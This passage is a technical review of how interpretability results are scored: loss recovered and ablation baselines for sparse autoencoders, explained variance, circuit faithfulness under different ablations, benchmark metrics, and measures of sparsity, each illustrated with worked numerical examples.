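The numerator is the loss the SAE adds, and the denominator is the loss the ablation adds. The same first and third runs can be used for every SAE at the site, so testing another takes only one more run.

The loss recovered score goes back to Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, who trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of the MLP in a one-layer transformer. They wanted the latents to explain a significant part of what the MLP does, as measured by the loss. They also looked for a single number to guide their work but reported finding nothing satisfactory. Rajamanoharan and colleagues adopted the score from them, with zero as the ablation value, and applied it to MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream of larger models. Karvonen and colleagues kept the zero baseline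 in SAEBench. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which cites SAEBench, describes its version of the score as ranging from 0 to 1, but the formula gives a negative score when a reconstruction raises the loss more than the ablation does.

### Changes that leave the ranking alone

Loss recovered is a ratio of differences in loss, so replacing every loss $L$ by $\alpha L + \beta$, with $\alpha$ positive, leaves it unchanged. It is therefore the same in nats and in bits.

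Loss recovered changes when it is computed from perplexity instead of loss. If the original loss is 3.0, the ablated loss is 5.0 and the loss with the SAE is 3.2, loss recovered is 90%. The corresponding perplexities are 20.1, 148.4 and 24.5, and the same formula gives 96.5%. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so it widens the gap between the original and the ablated network more than the gap that the SAE leaves. A paper that says an SAE "recovers 90% of performance" therefore needs to specify that it measures performance by loss.

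Changing the baseline also changes the score, but it can't change the order of SAEs at one site. If an SAE adds loss $\Delta$ and the ablation adds loss $D$, the score is $R = 1 - \Delta/D$. All SAEs at the site have the same $D$, so as long as $D$ is positive, a smaller $\Delta$ gives a higher score.

The shortfall from 100% is $\Delta/D$, so the ratio between two SAEs' shortfalls doesn't depend on the baseline either. Suppose one SAE adds 0.20 nats of loss and another adds 0.10. With $D = 2$ they score 90% and 95%, and with $D = 1.5$ they score 86.7% and 93.3%. The second SAE has half the shortfall of the first in both cases, but the difference between their scores grows from 5 points to about 6.7.

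The most common use of the score, comparing designs at the same site, therefore doesn't depend on which constant serves as the baseline. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared their design with an older one in this way, replacing zero with another constant would have changed the values on the vertical axis of their plots but not which design scored higher.

### When the baseline decides which site wins

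Across sites, the protection disappears, because each site has its own $D$. Here are invented numbers for the outputs of two MLPs in the same network:

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Loss with the SAE's reconstruction | 3.45 | 3.20 |
| Loss the SAE adds | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Loss after zero ablation | 12 | 5 |
| Loss after mean ablation | 5 | 4.5 |
| Loss recovered, zero baseline | 95% | 90% |
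| Loss recovered, mean baseline | 77.5% | 86.7% |

With the zero baseline, the SAE at A looks better. With the mean baseline, the SAE at B does. The networks, the SAEs and the text are the same in both cases, and the SAE at A adds more than twice as much loss throughout. Site A has the higher score whenever

$$\frac{\Delta_A}{\Delta_B} < \frac{D_A}{D_B}.$$

The left side is 2.25. The right side is 4.5 with zero ablation and 1.33 with mean ablation, so the choice of baseline determines which side is larger. The claim "SAEs capture site A better than site B" is neither true nor false until someone gives a reason for using one baseline. Shi and colleagues likewise list scores with zero and mean baselines as not comparable.

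The added loss may not be the right basis for comparison if someone wants to know what share of a site's contribution the SAE preserves. An added loss of 0.20 nats is more serious at a site that contributes little. But calculating that share correctly depends on $D$ being a good measure of the site's contribution.

When scores are averaged over sites, the choice of baseline can also change which SAE design scores higher. Suppose design P adds 0.45 nats at site A and 0.20 at site B, while design Q adds 0.30 and 0.25. Q is better at A and P is better at B under any baseline. On average, P scores higher with zero ablation (92.5% to 92.1%), but Q scores higher with mean ablation (84.2% to 82.1%). The ranking changes because $D$ is large at A under zero ablation, which shrinks the difference between the designs there and gives A very little weight in the average.

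### Zero, the mean or the best constant

A baseline of zero is simple and needs no data. For the neurons that Bricken and colleagues studied, it also has a clear interpretation, because a ReLU neuron with a value of zero is inactive. At most other sites, zero has no special meaning.

Pythia models, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues used, show how arbitrary the zero-ablation baseline can be. In each layer, the attention and MLP parts read the residual stream at the same point, and the network adds both outputs to it together. We can therefore subtract a constant vector $c$ from every MLP output and add $c$ to every attention output without changing the stream. Setting the new MLP output to zero then has the same effect as setting the old one to $c$, so by choosing $c$ we can make zero ablation equivalent to any constant replacement, including the mean. Mean ablation gives the same result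 before and after this change because the mean shifts with the outputs.

A zero baseline also counts the SAE's decoder bias $b_D$ towards its score. The SAE outputs this bias even when no latents are active. If the bias equals the mean activation, the SAE in the example would score 77.8% at A and 25% at B with no active latents, without using any information about the input. The reported 95% at A is 77.5% of the way from 77.8% to 100%, which equals the SAE's score with the mean baseline.

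The main argument for the mean comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They studied a task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The mean activation over such prompts keeps what the prompts share, such as grammar, and averages out the names. Replacing an activation with this mean removes the information the task needs, but still gives later layers an input similar to those they normally receive.

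Makelov and colleagues used the mean in a test that reverses the usual one. They replaced the reconstruction in each activation with the mean reconstruction and kept the SAE's error. If the error contains nothing relevant to the task, the network should do as badly as it does after mean ablation. The test can therefore detect useful information that the SAE left out.

The mean also depends on an arbitrary choice of text to average over. Averaging over sentences about Mary and John preserves much more information about such sentences than averaging over a sample of the web. The mean may also be a vector the network never produces. If an activation is near (10, 0) half the time and near (−10, 0) the other half, its mean is near (0, 0), and the later layers may handle this input badly.

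Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose searching for the constant that does the least damage. For a component whose normal value is $A(x)$, they replace that value on every input with

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x,a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the network's normal prediction, $M(x,a)$ is its prediction with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. Their reasoning is that an ablation does damage in two ways. It deletes information about the input, and it can also insert false information, for example by making later layers treat the input as a different one. Only the first kind of damage tells us how much the component's information mattered.

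No replacement that ignores the input does less damage on average than the best constant. This includes random replacements, whose average damage is an average over constants. Like the best constant, zero and the mean reveal nothing about the input, so any additional damage they do must come from false information.

This additional damage can be large. On the task with the names, Li and Janson ablated individual attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Small. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero and 33.0% as much as replacing it with the mean. If the first ratio held for the denominator of loss recovered, a score of 95% with a zero baseline would become 55% with the best constant as the baseline. These figures are for one task in one small model, so they can't be used to convert published scores.

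An optimal constant is a more principled zero point than the other two, but it has drawbacks. Li and Janson find it by gradient descent starting from the mean, so every site needs its own optimisation, which may stop short of the true minimum. The optimal constant also gives the smallest possible $D$, which can be close to zero. If the best constant adds only 0.05 nats, an SAE that adds 0.02 nats scores 60%, and an error of 0.01 nats in measuring the SAE's added loss changes the score by 20 percentage points.

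### Why scores crowd near 100%

The zero baseline causes the most trouble in the residual stream, because ablating the stream removes everything that earlier layers have computed. If the same constant vector replaces the stream at every position, attention in later layers can only average identical values, so the network makes the same prediction at every position.

At best, a constant makes the network predict each token according to how common it is. There is no reason to expect zero to come close to this, and it may make the network confidently predict a rare token everywhere. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a uniform guess gives a loss of $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$ nats, so an ablated loss of 12 is worse than guessing.

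With such a large $D$, even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Loss recovered was 98.2%, although the loss with the SAE in place was what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They argued that the zero baseline lets SAEs score well even when they explain very little of the network's behaviour.

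Crowding also makes real differences look trivial. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) compares three SAE designs at one site of Qwen3-8B and reports loss scores from 0.991 to 0.993. The shortfalls from 1 range from about 0.007 to 0.009, so the worst design adds nearly 30% more loss than the best, although rounding makes that figure uncertain. At a single site, plotting $1-R$ on a logarithmic axis avoids the problem. Since $\ln(1-R) = \ln\Delta - \ln D$, changing the baseline moves all the points up or down by the same distance.

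### Doing without a baseline

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) report the added loss itself. GPT-2 Small had a loss of 3.139 nats on their text, and three SAEs at layer 6 added 0.145, 0.144 and 0.125. These numbers don't depend on an ablation. A reader who prefers a percentage can calculate one by measuring an ablation, but can't recover the added loss from a percentage alone. However, Gao and colleagues point out that raw losses are hard to judge in absolute terms.

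The added loss can also fail to reflect changes in the network's predictions. Suppose the original network assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 to the correct next tokens at two positions, and with the SAE it assigns them 0.125 and 0.5. The average loss is 1.39 nats in both cases, so the SAE adds no loss and loss recovered is 100%, even though both predictions have changed considerably.

KL divergence detects this. It compares the original probabilities $p_i$ with the new ones $q_i$ over all possible next tokens:

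$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

KL divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the example, it averages 0.36 nats if the other tokens keep their relative proportions. The added loss is the better measure of how well the network still predicts text, while KL divergence is the better measure of whether it still behaves the same way. Loss recovered is supposed to measure how faithfully the reconstruction preserves behaviour, which is closer to what KL divergence measures.

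### Variance that the network hardly uses

Explained variance doesn't require a choice of ablation, since its baseline is always the mean. But it weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may have little to do with how much the network uses that direction. Suppose an activation varies along two directions, with variances of 16 and 1, and later layers use only the second. An SAE that reproduces only the first direction explains 94% of the variance and preserves none of the behaviour, while one that reproduces only the second explains 6% and preserves all of it.

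Braun and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. They trained ordinary SAEs to reconstruct activations, a second type to keep the network's final predictions close to the original ones, and a third type to keep both the final predictions and the activations in later layers close to the originals. Just before layer 10, one cluster of latents contained 593 from an ordinary SAE and only 2 from an SAE of the third type.

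The latents in this cluster all pointed away from the direction along which the activations vary most. Most of the variance along this direction comes from the first position of each text, where the activations are very large. The SAE of the third type reproduced the component in this direction almost perfectly at the first position (correlation 0.996) but poorly at all other positions (0.262).

To test whether this direction affected the output, Braun and colleagues replaced its component at every position after the first with the component from another text. The KL divergence from the original predictions was only 0.01, lower than for any of the other 29 directions with the most variance. The ordinary SAE had devoted 593 latents to a region where precision made almost no difference to the output. This mismatch is real, but those latents are just over 1% of the 46,080 the SAE started with,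 so the example doesn't show that most of an ordinary SAE is wasted.

The wider comparison suggests a larger effect. At layer 6, the ordinary SAE needed 69.4 active latents per position to keep the added loss to 0.145 nats, while the SAE trained only on final predictions needed 27.5 for 0.144. Part of this advantage arises because the second SAE was trained on something close to the score. It also left the activations in later layers much further from their original values, so the network may have reached similar predictions through different computations. A good behavioural score can't rule this out, which is why Braun and colleagues introduced the third type of SAE.

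A component that accounts for little of the variance can also have a large effect on the output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who represented concepts as vectors in a language model and isolated the part of each vector built from directions that strongly affect the output. This part contained 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it between two concepts brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest of the vector did so in 5%. The models are proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

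The score also depends on which positions go into the average. At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, activations at the first position have a length of about 3,000. If the activations at the other 1,023 positions of a text had a length of 100 and averaged to zero, the first position would supply about 47% of the total variance. An SAE that reconstructed the first position exactly and output the mean everywhere else would then have an explained variance of about 47%, which would fall to 0% if the first position were left out.

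### Length and direction

Most layers of a transformer normalise the residual stream before using it, so they respond mainly to the direction of an activation. Naihin and Stambler tested this on Qwen3-8B by swapping either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the predictions 219 times as much, measured by KL divergence, as swapping lengths.

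Explained variance counts errors in both direction and length. Suppose the mean activation is zero and each reconstruction has the right direction but only 15% of the right length. Explained variance is then $1 - 0.85^2$, or 28%. If we first scale every activation and reconstruction to length 1, it is 100%. The 15% is realistic: Braun and colleagues found that average relative length at layer 10 for one of their SAEs trained on predictions. When they normalised activations from layer 6 onward before comparing them, the explained variance of such SAEs rose considerably, though the overall pattern stayed similar. Gao and colleagues scale activations to length 1 before they train an SAE or measure its error. Their figures and those of a paper that skips this step therefore measure different quantities, even if both use the same formula.

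Naihin and Stambler apply the same idea to how an SAE selects its active latents. In the usual design, longer activations produce larger latent values, so a latent can be selected because a token's activation is long. The new design selects latents mainly by the angle between the activation and the latent's direction, and training determines how much length still affects the selection. Explained variance was almost the same, at 0.770 for the usual design and 0.771 for the best version of the new one. But classifiers limited to the single best latent for a concept were right 66.7% of the time with the usual design and 81.3% with the new one.

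On the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, the usual design's explained variance was −184, compared with 0.770 overall, and its reconstructions were 9.5 times too long. Naihin and Stambler attribute the difference to the small variance within this quarter, which makes the denominator small. That can't fully explain it. If all these reconstructions were 9.5 times too long, their squared errors alone would be at least 18 times the total variance, and the overall score could be no higher than −17. The overall figure was probably averaged differently or leaves out some tokens. The example is still a good reason to report explained variance separately for long and short activations.

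A reconstruction that gets the stream's direction exactly right can still change the network's predictions if it gets the length wrong. Later layers normalise the stream when they read it, but they add their updates to the unnormalised stream. If a reconstruction shrinks the stream to 15% of its length, an update of unchanged size becomes almost seven times as large relative to the stream.

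## Circuit faithfulness and the choice of ablation

Loss recovered uses an ablation only to set the 0% point, so changing the ablation can't change the ranking of SAEs at one site. Circuit tests depend much more on the ablation, because the circuit runs alongside the replacement values in every measurement. Changing those values can change which of two circuits in the same network scores higher.

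### The indirect object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied example, a circuit in GPT-2 Small that performs the name task Makelov and colleagues later used to test SAEs. In a prompt like "After Mary and John reached the station, John handed a ticket to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The corrupted version replaces the names with three unrelated ones, as in "After Alice and Bob reached the station, Carol handed a ticket to", so that no name is repeated and nothing in the prompt favours Alice over Bob.

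Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the model's final score (logit) for the right name minus its score for the other name. This difference has a natural zero, where the model assigns both names equal probability. GPT-2 Small's average was 3.56. On a prompt with that difference, the model assigns the right name about 35 times the probability of the other.

The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, others keep later heads from attending to it, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. Two "negative name movers" push against the right answer. The faithfulness of the circuit is the percentage of the full model's logit difference that it recovers:

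$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{average logit difference of the circuit}}{\text{average logit difference of the full model}} \times 100\%.$$

The circuit scored 87% when Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's mean over corrupted prompts. Zero ablation had given noisy results. A mean over the original prompts would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, because every original prompt repeats one. They took a separate mean for each sentence template, since a position that holds a verb in one template may hold a name in another.

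### Six choices behind one percentage

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that together define an ablation. The seven earlier papers it compares each used a different combination.

| Choice | Options | Original test of the name circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the units | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, SAE latents | Heads |
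| What to ablate | Whole components, single connections (edges), or complete paths from input to output | Whole components |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, a mean, or the activation from another prompt (resampling) | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Specific positions |
| Direction | Destroy information in a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run | Destroy |
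| Set | The circuit, or everything else | Everything else |

Miller and colleagues then varied several of these choices for the same circuit. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one receives. The scores were substantially higher with edge ablations. At the specified positions, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. This is worrying because edge ablation at specific positions is the closest test of what Wang and colleagues had claimed.

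Resampling from corrupted prompts gave lower scores than using means, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Ablating at all positions also lowered the scores. Computing each mean from more corrupted prompts steadily raised them; the original test had used about seven per template. Scores were also higher when the repeated name came first ("John and Mary" instead of "Mary and John"). *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case in the same model. An automatic method found a circuit from prompts in which the repeated name came second. The circuit's faithfulness was −0.12 on such prompts but 0.20 when the repeated name came first.

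The size of the units affects which circuit one finds. A search method in the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) found a circuit for this task that scored 0.89 on one faithfulness test and 1.00 on another, but contained none of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. Twelve of its 15 components were MLPs. Wang and colleagues had left all the MLPs running and counted only heads, so the two circuits partly reflect different decisions about what to treat as background.

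### Dividing before or after averaging

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. One could also calculate a percentage for each prompt and average the percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 divided by 2.25, or 88.9%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores on the real circuit by dividing first.

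If $F_i$ and $M_i$ are the logit differences of the circuit and the full model on prompt $i$, then

$$\frac{\sum_i F_i}{\sum_i M_i} = \sum_i \frac{M_i}{\sum_j M_j}\cdot\frac{F_i}{M_i}.$$

The ratio of means is therefore also an average of the percentages, but it weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference. In the example, the second prompt gets a ninth of the weight in the ratio of means and half the weight in the mean of ratios. If the full model's difference on that prompt were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the percentage would be 10,000% and would dominate the mean of ratios. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

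The ratio of means avoids this problem, but it allows errors to cancel. The circuit in the example is 1 too low on one prompt and 0.5 too high on the other. A rival circuit with logit differences of 3.4 and 0.4 is closer to the full model on both prompts, but it looks worse by the ratio of means, which is only 84.4%. It looks better by the mean of ratios, because its 82.5% is closer to 100% than the original circuit's 137.5%. The average absolute gap measures closeness to the full model directly, and it is 0.75 for the original circuit and 0.35 for the rival.

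Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the variation between prompts is largely benign. They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so that no circuit had to compromise between prompts, and some scores were still very poor. These came mostly from prompts on which the full model's behaviour was close to zero, even though the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. This explains the extreme outliers well, but it is less convincing for the ordinary prompts in the study by Miller and colleagues, where the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, a figure that outliers hardly affect.

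### A program compiled into a transformer

Nobody knows the correct circuits for GPT-2 Small, so Miller and colleagues also used Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into the weights of tiny transformers. One program outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. In the compiled model, one connection runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer, and the only information the model uses from this connection is the position of each character.

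Whether the connection that carries character positions belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation. Setting it to zero deletes the positions and breaks the program, so the circuit must include it. Resampling replaces its activation with the one from another input, which encodes the same positions. The output stays the same, so the circuit can leave the connection out.

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues used such models to test three automatic methods for finding circuits. Their answer key contained the connections needed under zero ablation, but the methods used resampling or an approximation to it, and none of them fully recovered the key. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to rank single connections instead of whole components, and compared the results with the connections needed under resampling. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly, both for this program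 and for another that reverses its input. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from the answer key.

### Is the ablation part of the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task, so a circuit can be called the best for a set of prompts only relative to a particular ablation and metric. In the names example, a circuit tested with zero ablation has to include the components that carry the information that a name should come next. Mean ablation supplies that information from outside the circuit, so the circuit only has to determine which name it should be.

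"The circuit is 87% faithful" is therefore incomplete in the same way as "today is 1.10 times as hot". But the claim being made often settles some of the six choices, as Miller and colleagues partly accept. A claim about connections needs edge ablations, and a claim about certain positions needs ablations that distinguish those positions. If the intended score is an average over a distribution of prompts, the effect of sample size is a reason to use more prompts, because a larger sample estimates that average better.

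The choice between mean ablation and resampling is harder to settle. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. With resampling it was never right, because the replacement always came from an athlete who plays a different sport. Resampling therefore supplies a wrong answer as well as removing the right one, and a circuit passes only if it gives the right answer anyway. This test is reasonable if the claim is that nothing outside the circuit matters for telling the sports apart, but it is stricter than testing what the circuit can do without outside information.

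Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how much the choice of ablation affects the ranking of circuits. They made variants of known circuits by swapping components in and out, and compared only circuits of equal size. They scored faithfulness by the KL divergence between a circuit's predictions and the full model's, then checked the scores against the circuits' answers on new prompts. They measured those answers under resampling, whichever ablation the score used. In one task, the model has to complete a phrase such as "from the year 1345 to the year 13" with a later year. There, the circuit with worse answers got the better faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zero ablation. But zero ablation wasn't always the worst choice. When they compared the circuit of Wang and colleagues with its variants, the worse circuit got the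 better score in 33.9% of pairs with mean ablation and only 3.9% with zero ablation.

The answers they checked against also came from resampling, so the high figures for zero and mean ablation show that the choice of ablation changes the results, but not which choice is right. Using resampling for both the faithfulness scores and the reference answers gives cleaner evidence. Among circuits that four automatic methods found in pretrained language models, the worse circuit then had the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The average loss in these cases was less than two percentage points, so many of the pairs were close. Geng and colleagues also took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's own signals outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration corrected the ranking, both on the original prompts and on new ones. They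 tried up to 50 restorations per pair, which makes success easier, but in 60 pairs restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

### Probability or logit difference

The measure of performance can also change which parts of a network look important. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared measures in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored one component's activation from the clean run, and measured how much of the original answer returned. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

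By this standard, measuring effects by probability missed one of the two negative name movers. The original answer had an average probability of only 0.03 on the corrupted prompts, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03. The cutoff was a fall of 0.027, and restoring this head caused a fall of 0.022. The logit difference has no such floor, and measuring by it identified the head. Probability can also exaggerate some effects and understate others. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

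In another experiment, probability and logit difference ranked token positions in opposite orders. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupted the subject with random noise, and restored MLP outputs at different tokens. The total effect at the subject's last token was 1.74 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference. When they instead corrupted the prompt by substituting another landmark, the last token had the larger effect on both measures, by a factor of 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference.

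Zhang and Nanda recommend substitution over noise because noise seems to damage the mechanism under study. On clean prompts, the name mover heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they put 0.26 on it and 0.21 on the other name. Zhang and Nanda also recommend the logit difference, partly because it is unaffected by a head that raises the scores of all names equally. This is an advantage if the task is to choose between two names, but a defect if the task includes predicting that a name comes next.

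### What the benchmark fixed

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced, removes much of this freedom by decree. It fixes the tasks and pairs every prompt with a particular corrupted one, because the pairing largely defines the task. If the corrupted prompt contains a random name, for instance, the model has to prefer the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name. The benchmark uses the logit difference and defines faithfulness as

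$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(C)$, $m(N)$ and $m(\varnothing)$ are the logit differences of the circuit, the full model and the model with everything ablated. A score of 0 now means that the circuit does no better than having no circuit at all. Suppose a full model has a logit difference of 3.56 and a circuit has 3.10, which is 87% by the older formula. If the fully ablated model prefers the wrong name by 3.56, the new formula gives 93.5%.

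Mueller and colleagues also use separate metrics for two aims that researchers had often confused. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. If one method's circuits score 1.3 at every size and another's score 0.9, the first method has the better performance ratio and the second has the better distance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which adopted both metrics, suggests using the ratio when the aim is to find components that help performance, and the distance when the aim is to explain the whole algorithm, including parts that hurt performance. However, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that the distance can penalise a method for correctly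 including harmful components, because they lower faithfulness.

Averaging over circuit sizes avoids choosing a single cutoff, but it requires choosing a scale for the horizontal axis. The benchmark measures size as a proportion of all connections, so circuits with under 10% of the connections, the ones people most hope to understand, account for only a tenth of the area. A logarithmic axis would give them much more weight and could change the methods' ranking.

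The benchmark's results show how much it matters to search and test with the same ablation. All its tests replace activations with those from the paired prompt. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, a search method that used the same replacement had a distance of 0.03 (lower is better), compared with 0.29 when it used means and 0.30 when it used the optimal constants of Li and Janson. Mueller and colleagues had expected this, since only the first search resembled the test. They also trained a small model to contain a known circuit, so that they could score the method against the true connections. On that model, paired prompts did worst, scoring 0.73, compared with 0.78 for means and 0.77 for optimal constants (higher is better). These differences are small and come from one model, but they are a reason to doubt that paired prompts find more accurate circuits in general.

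Later papers have adopted parts of this standard. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts the fully ablated model's score and averages before dividing, but uses mean ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for a KL divergence, where lower is better, so readers can't tell from the word alone which direction is good.

### Necessity and sufficiency scores

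Barez and colleagues propose separate scores for whether a behaviour needs a set of components and whether those components are enough. If $M$ is average performance, then

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without the components}}}{M_{\text{full}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{only the components}}}{M_{\text{full}}}.$$

Neither formula subtracts a baseline, so $M$ has to be on a ratio scale, with a zero that isn't arbitrary. The logit difference has such a zero. Average log-probability doesn't work, because its zero is perfect prediction. If ablating the components lowers it from −1 to −3, the necessity score is −200%, even though the components helped.

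Accuracy's natural zero may be the wrong baseline for measuring necessity. Suppose an ablation reduces accuracy on four-choice questions from 90% to 25%, the level expected from guessing. Necessity is 72%, even though the model now does no better than guessing. If another ablation reduces accuracy on open-ended questions from 80% to 20%, necessity is 75%, so those components look more necessary for their task. Measured from chance, which is close to zero for open-ended questions, the figures are 100% and about 75%, and the order reverses. This reversal can't happen within a single task as long as $M_{\text{full}}$ is positive, because all components have the same $M_{\text{full}}$.

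For patching experiments, Barez and colleagues use a score that subtracts a baseline and divides for each pair of prompts before averaging. They warn that the denominator can be close to zero and that the score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The necessity and sufficiency scores average before dividing, so a few prompts with weak behaviour can't dominate them in the same way. Barez and colleagues also recommend ablating random sets of components of the same size, to show how much of a high necessity score comes from removing that many components.

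## How sparsity is counted

A fair comparison uses circuits of equal size or SAEs of equal sparsity. Circuit size is a simple count, but sparsity is less clear because people use the word both for activations that need few latents and for activations in which a few latents carry most of the activity.

### Four measures

Let $c_1,\dots,c_N$ be the nonnegative values of an SAE's $N$ latents at one position. L0 is the number of nonzero values (papers report its average over positions), L1 is the sum of the values, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. When $k$ latents are equally active and the rest are off, L1/L2 equals $\sqrt{k}$, so $(\text{L1}/\text{L2})^2$ is a kind of effective number of active latents.

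Economists use the Gini index to measure inequality of wealth. To compute it, we sort the values from smallest, $c_{(1)}$, to largest, $c_{(N)}$:

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_j c_j}\cdot\frac{N-k+\frac12}{N}.$$

It is 0 when all values are equal and close to 1 when one latent out of many has all the activity. If $k$ latents are equally active and the rest are off, it is $1-k/N$.

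| Measure | (5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0) | (10, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | Double every value | Add a copy of every latent | Add six latents that are off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (lower is sparser) | 3 | 4 | No change | Doubles | No change |
| L1 (lower is sparser) | 15 | 13 | Doubles | Doubles | No change |
| L1/L2 (lower is sparser) | 1.73 | 1.28 | No change | Rises by 41% | No change |
| Gini (higher is sparser) | 0.50 | 0.68 | No change | No change | Rises to 0.75 and 0.84 |

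The first activation is sparser by L0, but the second is sparser by the other three measures. L0 counts the latents a person would have to look up to account for the whole activation, while L1/L2 and the Gini index measure how unevenly the activity is spread. Looking up only the strongest latent would cover a third of the activity in the first activation and 77% in the second. Whether the second activation is sparser therefore depends on which of these two attributes is meant.

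### Why an L1 penalty needs fixed decoder norms

L0 is hard to train on because a small change to a latent's value usually doesn't change the count, and so gives no gradient. The usual substitute is a penalty on L1. On its own, this penalty doesn't constrain the SAE, because a latent with a ReLU can be rescaled in the same way as a ReLU neuron. If we divide the latent's encoder weights and bias by 10 and multiply its decoder direction by 10, every reconstruction stays the same, but the latent contributes a tenth as much to L1. We can bring the penalty as close to zero as we like by doing this to all the latents with larger and larger factors.

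L1/L2 and the Gini index have the same weakness. Rescaling only the first latent of (10, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) in this way gives (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), which has an L1/L2 ratio of 2.00 and a Gini index of 0.33. Both measures now rank (5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0) as sparser, although neither reconstruction has changed. L0 is still 4, and is the only one of the four measures that this rescaling does not change.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses two common remedies. One SAE design keeps every decoder direction at length 1. Another multiplies each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction before applying the penalty. Either way, the penalty then depends on the length of the vector that a latent adds to the reconstruction. Like explained variance, this length still depends on the coordinates at the site.

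The size of the activations matters too. If activations at one layer are 10 times as large as at another, the squared error is 100 times as large but L1 only 10 times, so the same penalty coefficient has a tenth of the influence. An L1 penalty also rewards the SAE for making every latent's value a little too small. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, a paper of 2025 on a related kind of autoencoder, avoids this by penalising a version of L1/L2 instead. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) uses the Hoyer density,

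$$\frac{\mathrm{L1}/\mathrm{L2}-1}{\sqrt{n}-1},$$

which is 0 when one of $n$ values is active and 1 when all are equal. Shrinking every value by the same factor doesn't change it.

A follow-up, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), computes this density for one latent across many positions, which doesn't measure how sparse each position is. Suppose the same 10 latents out of 1,000 are on at every position, each with a constant value. Each position is sparse, with an L0 of 10, but each of those 10 latents has the highest possible density across positions, and none of them distinguishes one input from another.

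### Six criteria from the study of inequality

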